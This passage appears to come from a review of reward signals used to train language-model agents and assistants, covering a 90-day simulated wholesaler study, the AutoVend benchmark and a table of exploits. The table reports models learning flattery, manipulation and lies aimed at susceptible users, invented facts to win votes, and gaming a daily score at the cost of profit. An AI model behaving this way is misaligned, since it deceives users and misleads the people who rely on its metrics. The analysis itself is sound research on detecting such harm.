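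The longest simulation tests whether short-term metrics track profit. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a model does the buying for a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. If it delivers too little, restaurants order less in the following weeks. Optimizing a daily score for restocking individual items raised the score but reduced profit over the 90 days. The profit figure subtracts unsellable stock and the expected loss of future orders, so a model could not gain by neglecting customers near the end.

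The final method had the model continue from situations that stronger models had reached in earlier runs. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. The drop in large losses is one of the few results in this area that concern extreme outcomes, and training seems to have made them rarer.

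Other simulated businesses have been used only to test models, not to train them. *AutoVend* (2026), for example, has models run 20 vending machines for 180 days and scores the models on their final net assets. No published study appears to have trained a language model on uncapped revenue from real customers.

### General changes and rare harm

The table compares the systems in which researchers or users found a fault.

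| Training signal | Most that one action can earn | Exploit or fault | How widespread it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, Meta's assistant | a predicted probability of one | cheerful tone, needless goodbyes | tone in general, goodbyes in 2.8% of replies |
| Preference model, Meta's characters | no fixed limit | overfitting, possibly including emojis | at least 41% of replies to users |
| Ratings and other rewards, GPT-4o | not reported | flattery and agreement | general manner |
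| Ratings, simulated users | one good rating | manipulation and lies | concentrated on susceptible users, even at 2% |
| Votes, simulated audiences | one win | invented or distorted facts | about 1% to 7% of messages |
| User responses, Composer | not reported | invalid tool calls, needless questions | tasks it was likely to fail |
| Daily restocking score, simulated wholesaler | not reported | lower profit over 90 days | not reported |

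None of these studies measured how heavy-tailed its reward or error was. Hearts, ratings and votes are capped, so the signal itself can't have a heavy upper tail. A preference model's score has no such cap, but win rates don't show how extreme the scores were.

The table shows few rare, severe exploits, but most of these studies checked only averages and could have missed them. Williams and colleagues looked specifically for harm to a small group and found it. In Meta's test of hearts, a situation that arises once in 10,000 prompts would have occurred about 100 times per version. Even if the model's reply had done serious harm every time, the average scores for hearts, helpfulness and safety would hardly have changed.
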